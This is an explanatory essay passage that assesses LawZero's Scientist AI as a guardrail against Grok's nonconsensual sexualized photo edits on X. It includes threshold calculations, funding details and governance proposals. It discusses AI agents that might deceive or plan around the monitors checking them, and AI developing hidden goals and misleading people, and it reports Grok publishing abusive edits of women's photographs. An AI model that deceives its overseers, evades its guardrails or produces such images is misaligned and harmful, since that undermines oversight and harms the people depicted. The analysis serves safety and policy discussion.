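1. Scientist AI works out the plausible interpretations of the rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the other AI's output would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above the threshold, the software blocks the output.

People disagree about whether a bikini edit like those on X is "intimate", and several laws exclude it. Under this procedure, a rule against intimate pictures without consent would probably still cover it, because the words "at least one" in the second step mean that one plausible reading is enough. A company could not rely on the narrowest reading unless it wrote the rule that way.

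LawZero describes a slightly different check for Scientist AI's own answers. The system estimates the chance of harm if it releases an answer and compares it with the chance of harm if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance of success at 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so it gives no answer.

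Applying that comparison to photographs could create a loophole. If a user could easily get the same picture from a nudification app, another tool that makes it adds less harm. But this would be a poor excuse for the @Grok account, because it posted the picture beneath the woman's own photograph, where her friends might see it.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a stranger replies to a woman's holiday photograph and asks for a version in a bikini. The system estimates a 95% chance that she has not agreed to the edit, and a 98% chance that the result would count as sexualized under at least one plausible reading of the rule. If the two are independent, the risk of a violation is:

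$$0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.93$$

If the stranger asks only to remove a passer-by from the background, the woman is just as unlikely to have agreed, but the chance of a sexualized result might be 1%, so the risk is also about 1%. Almost any threshold would block the first request and allow the second.

Other requests are harder to judge. A swimming club might want its team in matching swimsuits on a poster, or a woman might edit her own picture from a second account. Suppose that users send 10,000 editing requests, of which 1,000 are abusive and 9,000 harmless, and that the system sorts them by estimated risk:

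| Estimated risk | Abusive requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 20 | 8,010 |
| 5% to 20% | 80 | 630 |
| 20% to 50% | 150 | 270 |
| Above 50% | 750 | 90 |

The company's choice of threshold then has these results:

| Block requests above | Abusive requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 (25%) | 90 (1%) |
| 20% | 100 (10%) | 360 (4%) |
| 5% | 20 (2%) | 990 (11%) |

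Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% blocks 150 more abusive edits and 270 more harmless ones, or fewer than two harmless edits per abusive one. Lowering it from 20% to 5% blocks only 80 more abusive edits and another 630 harmless ones, or about eight harmless edits per abusive one.

Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *h* be the harm done by an abusive picture and *c* the cost of refusing a harmless edit. Blocking a request with risk *r* prevents an expected harm of *rh*, at an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*c*. The company should therefore block whenever *r* is above the threshold

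$$t = \frac{c}{c + h}$$

Setting the threshold at 50% means treating allowing an abusive picture and refusing a harmless edit as equally bad. At 20%, allowing the abusive picture counts as four times as bad, and at 5%, 19 times as bad. A woman whose picture strangers have sexualized would probably choose a much lower threshold than Musk would.

Scientist AI could not settle that disagreement. LawZero says it can predict whether an action would violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle. Someone still has to choose the threshold, which is close to what Bengio meant when he told The Guardian that the matter was not purely technical.

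The example also assumes that the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the requests rated at 30% risk are abusive. Estimates of consent would be difficult to calibrate. Many people never learn that somebody has edited their photograph, so a developer would have few reliable records of who had agreed.

No guardrail of this kind would be perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a general limit for language models that can produce any finite text. A guard can block everything forbidden and allow everything permitted only if an algorithm can decide whether any output breaks the rule. For some rules no such algorithm exists, and blocking every forbidden output then means blocking infinitely many permitted ones. The proof concerns text and doesn't show how often mistakes happen in practice. Most of the requests on X were easy cases, and the proof doesn't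 excuse a company for failing to block those.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, six months before the surge on X. By late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no finished guardrail that another company could install. In one paper's experiments, existing language models often detected with perfect accuracy when researchers disturbed their internal activity, but this result has little to do with filtering images.

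The 2025 paper also includes a short-term plan to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail by training it to generate short explanations of possible harm. Bengio and colleagues say this would be less reliable than the full system, which they want to train from scratch. A version of the short-term plan would have been the more realistic option for xAI in 2025, and would have resembled the filters other companies already used.

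LawZero's main publication of 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), argues formally that the system would be safe. It addresses the danger that an AI develops goals its designers never intended and misleads people in order to pursue them. The paper proposes never rewarding the system in training for the real-world consequences of its answers, so that the system has no reason to steer events. Under the paper's stated assumptions, training is then extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

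LawZero acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its press release for the paper, that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse, which is what happened on X. LawZero has also proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. An ordinary image filter can be badly designed or set too loosely, but nobody has suggested that xAI's filters failed because they had secret goals. The strongest argument for Scientist AI over a simpler filter, that it has no such goals, therefore has little bearing on this case.

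It could matter more for AI agents, which might try to deceive whatever is checking them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a guardrail would probably cost about as much to run as the guarded system, and questions why anyone would then use the untrusted system. Scientist AI could not replace an image editor, because it estimates probabilities and does not make pictures. The cost objection is more serious, because Grok was publishing nearly half a million images a day at the height of the surge. A simpler filter would very likely have been cheaper, and good enough for most of the requests.

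LawZero now has far more money to pursue the idea. It started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the starting sum at $40 million, which is probably the same US$30 million in Canadian dollars. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced support of C$300 million according to news reports, or "up to" that amount according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) says LawZero will use the money to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada.

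### People of moral standing on the board

LawZero announced its board on the day The Guardian published Bengio's interview. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs it. The other members are the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the research institute where LawZero began; and Bengio. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was the first member of a separate advisory council. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, has since joined the council, whose members are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*.

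LawZero says the board and the council will oversee strategy and keep the organisation to its mission of developing AI as a global public good. Their priorities for the first year included fundraising, computing and international growth. These are normal tasks for the board of a young nonprofit, but they are little evidence of how such people would behave at a company like xAI. LawZero has no shareholders and no popular product, so its directors have probably not had to choose between safety and a feature that was bringing in users.

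LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that market and government pressures cannot compromise its work on safety. This independence will be harder to maintain now that two governments are likely to become its largest funders. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that AI is built "on Canadian terms". There is no sign that either government has interfered, but if LawZero's board wanted to refuse a funder's request, it would need to be ready to lose the money.

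Besides a good reputation, well-known directors at xAI would have had to see the company's risk assessments and the press reports of May 2025. They would also have needed the power to delay or suspend a feature, and protection from dismissal by the person they were supposed to restrain.

xAI's history suggests that the last condition would have been the hardest to meet. Musk founded the company in 2023 as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to some public purpose as well as to profit. It had dropped that status by May 2024. He already controlled X as well, and in March 2025 he merged the two companies. Two separate owners might have argued about whether to let a chatbot post edited photographs under people's names. If staff did warn Musk about Grok's content, as one of Gold's sources said, the information had already reached the top, and what xAI lacked was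 somebody who could overrule him.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees cannot hold Anthropic stock directly. A similar body at xAI could have appointed directors who did not owe their positions to Musk. Those directors could have told management to keep the refusals Grok had started giving in May 2025, or to turn off editing of other people's photographs until the filters worked.

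Even so, a trust that chooses directors does not review every product. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was among the companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The trust did not prevent this, though it may have agreed with the decision.

A board would also have been slow. The surge on X took little more than a week over the New Year holiday, and a board might not have met in that time. It would have had to act months earlier or give a senior safety officer the authority to switch the feature off. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found nobody at xAI with that kind of defined authority over the company's most serious risks.

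Bengio's remedy is also hard to reconcile with some of his later views. In April he objected to "private individuals" making decisions about AI that affect everybody else, and a board of distinguished people is still a group of private individuals. To meet his objection, somebody outside the company would need a say in choosing its members or reviewing their decisions. In October, Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave frontier companies. Directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, so they have a better chance than employees of changing a company from inside, unless the chief executive can dismiss them first.

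### A guardrail that a company can decline

The main objection to Scientist AI as a remedy is that xAI did not need it. Simpler filters already existed, other companies were using them, and Grok had refused these requests for a time. xAI lacked the will to use such filters. If it was free to reject a simple filter, it could just as easily have rejected a sophisticated one from LawZero, or installed it with a threshold so high that it blocked almost nothing.

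This objection is largely right about the images on X, and Bengio accepts the general point. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues write that technical solutions alone cannot mitigate the risks they discuss and that laws, legal incentives and international treaties are also needed.

A supporter of Scientist AI could reply that better tools make better laws possible. Lawmakers are reluctant to require something that nobody can build or that only the largest companies can afford. A cheap check from an independent supplier would make it easier to require every company that offers photo editing to have safeguards, and to verify that they work. X and xAI had not shown Canada's Privacy Commissioner that their new safeguards worked. With a check like the one in the example, a regulator could ask for the check's threshold, the share of requests it blocked and a sample of its decisions.

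Verification need not be expensive. Suppose the law allowed no more than 2% of abusive requests to succeed. If the true rate were 2%, the chance that a product would refuse 149 test requests in a row would be

$$0.98^{149} \approx 0.05$$

A regulator who sent about 150 varied requests and got only refusals could therefore be fairly confident that the product met the standard, at least for similar requests. In January, nine Reuters reporters needed only 55 requests to show that Grok fell far short of that standard.

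But Reuters did this without Scientist AI. The reply is a good argument for independent checks and a legal duty to pass them, but for photo editing, an ordinary filter from an outside company could serve the same purpose. The case for LawZero's system would be stronger where simple filters are inadequate, such as with agents that can plan around them. But in those cases the check may cost as much to run as the system it guards, which would make a legal duty to use it harder to impose.

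The law would also have to set the threshold, or at least a maximum rate of missed abuse. Otherwise a company could install the check, set the threshold at 99% and truthfully say that it had a guardrail. The bikini request in the example had a risk of 93%, so with that threshold the company would have published the picture.
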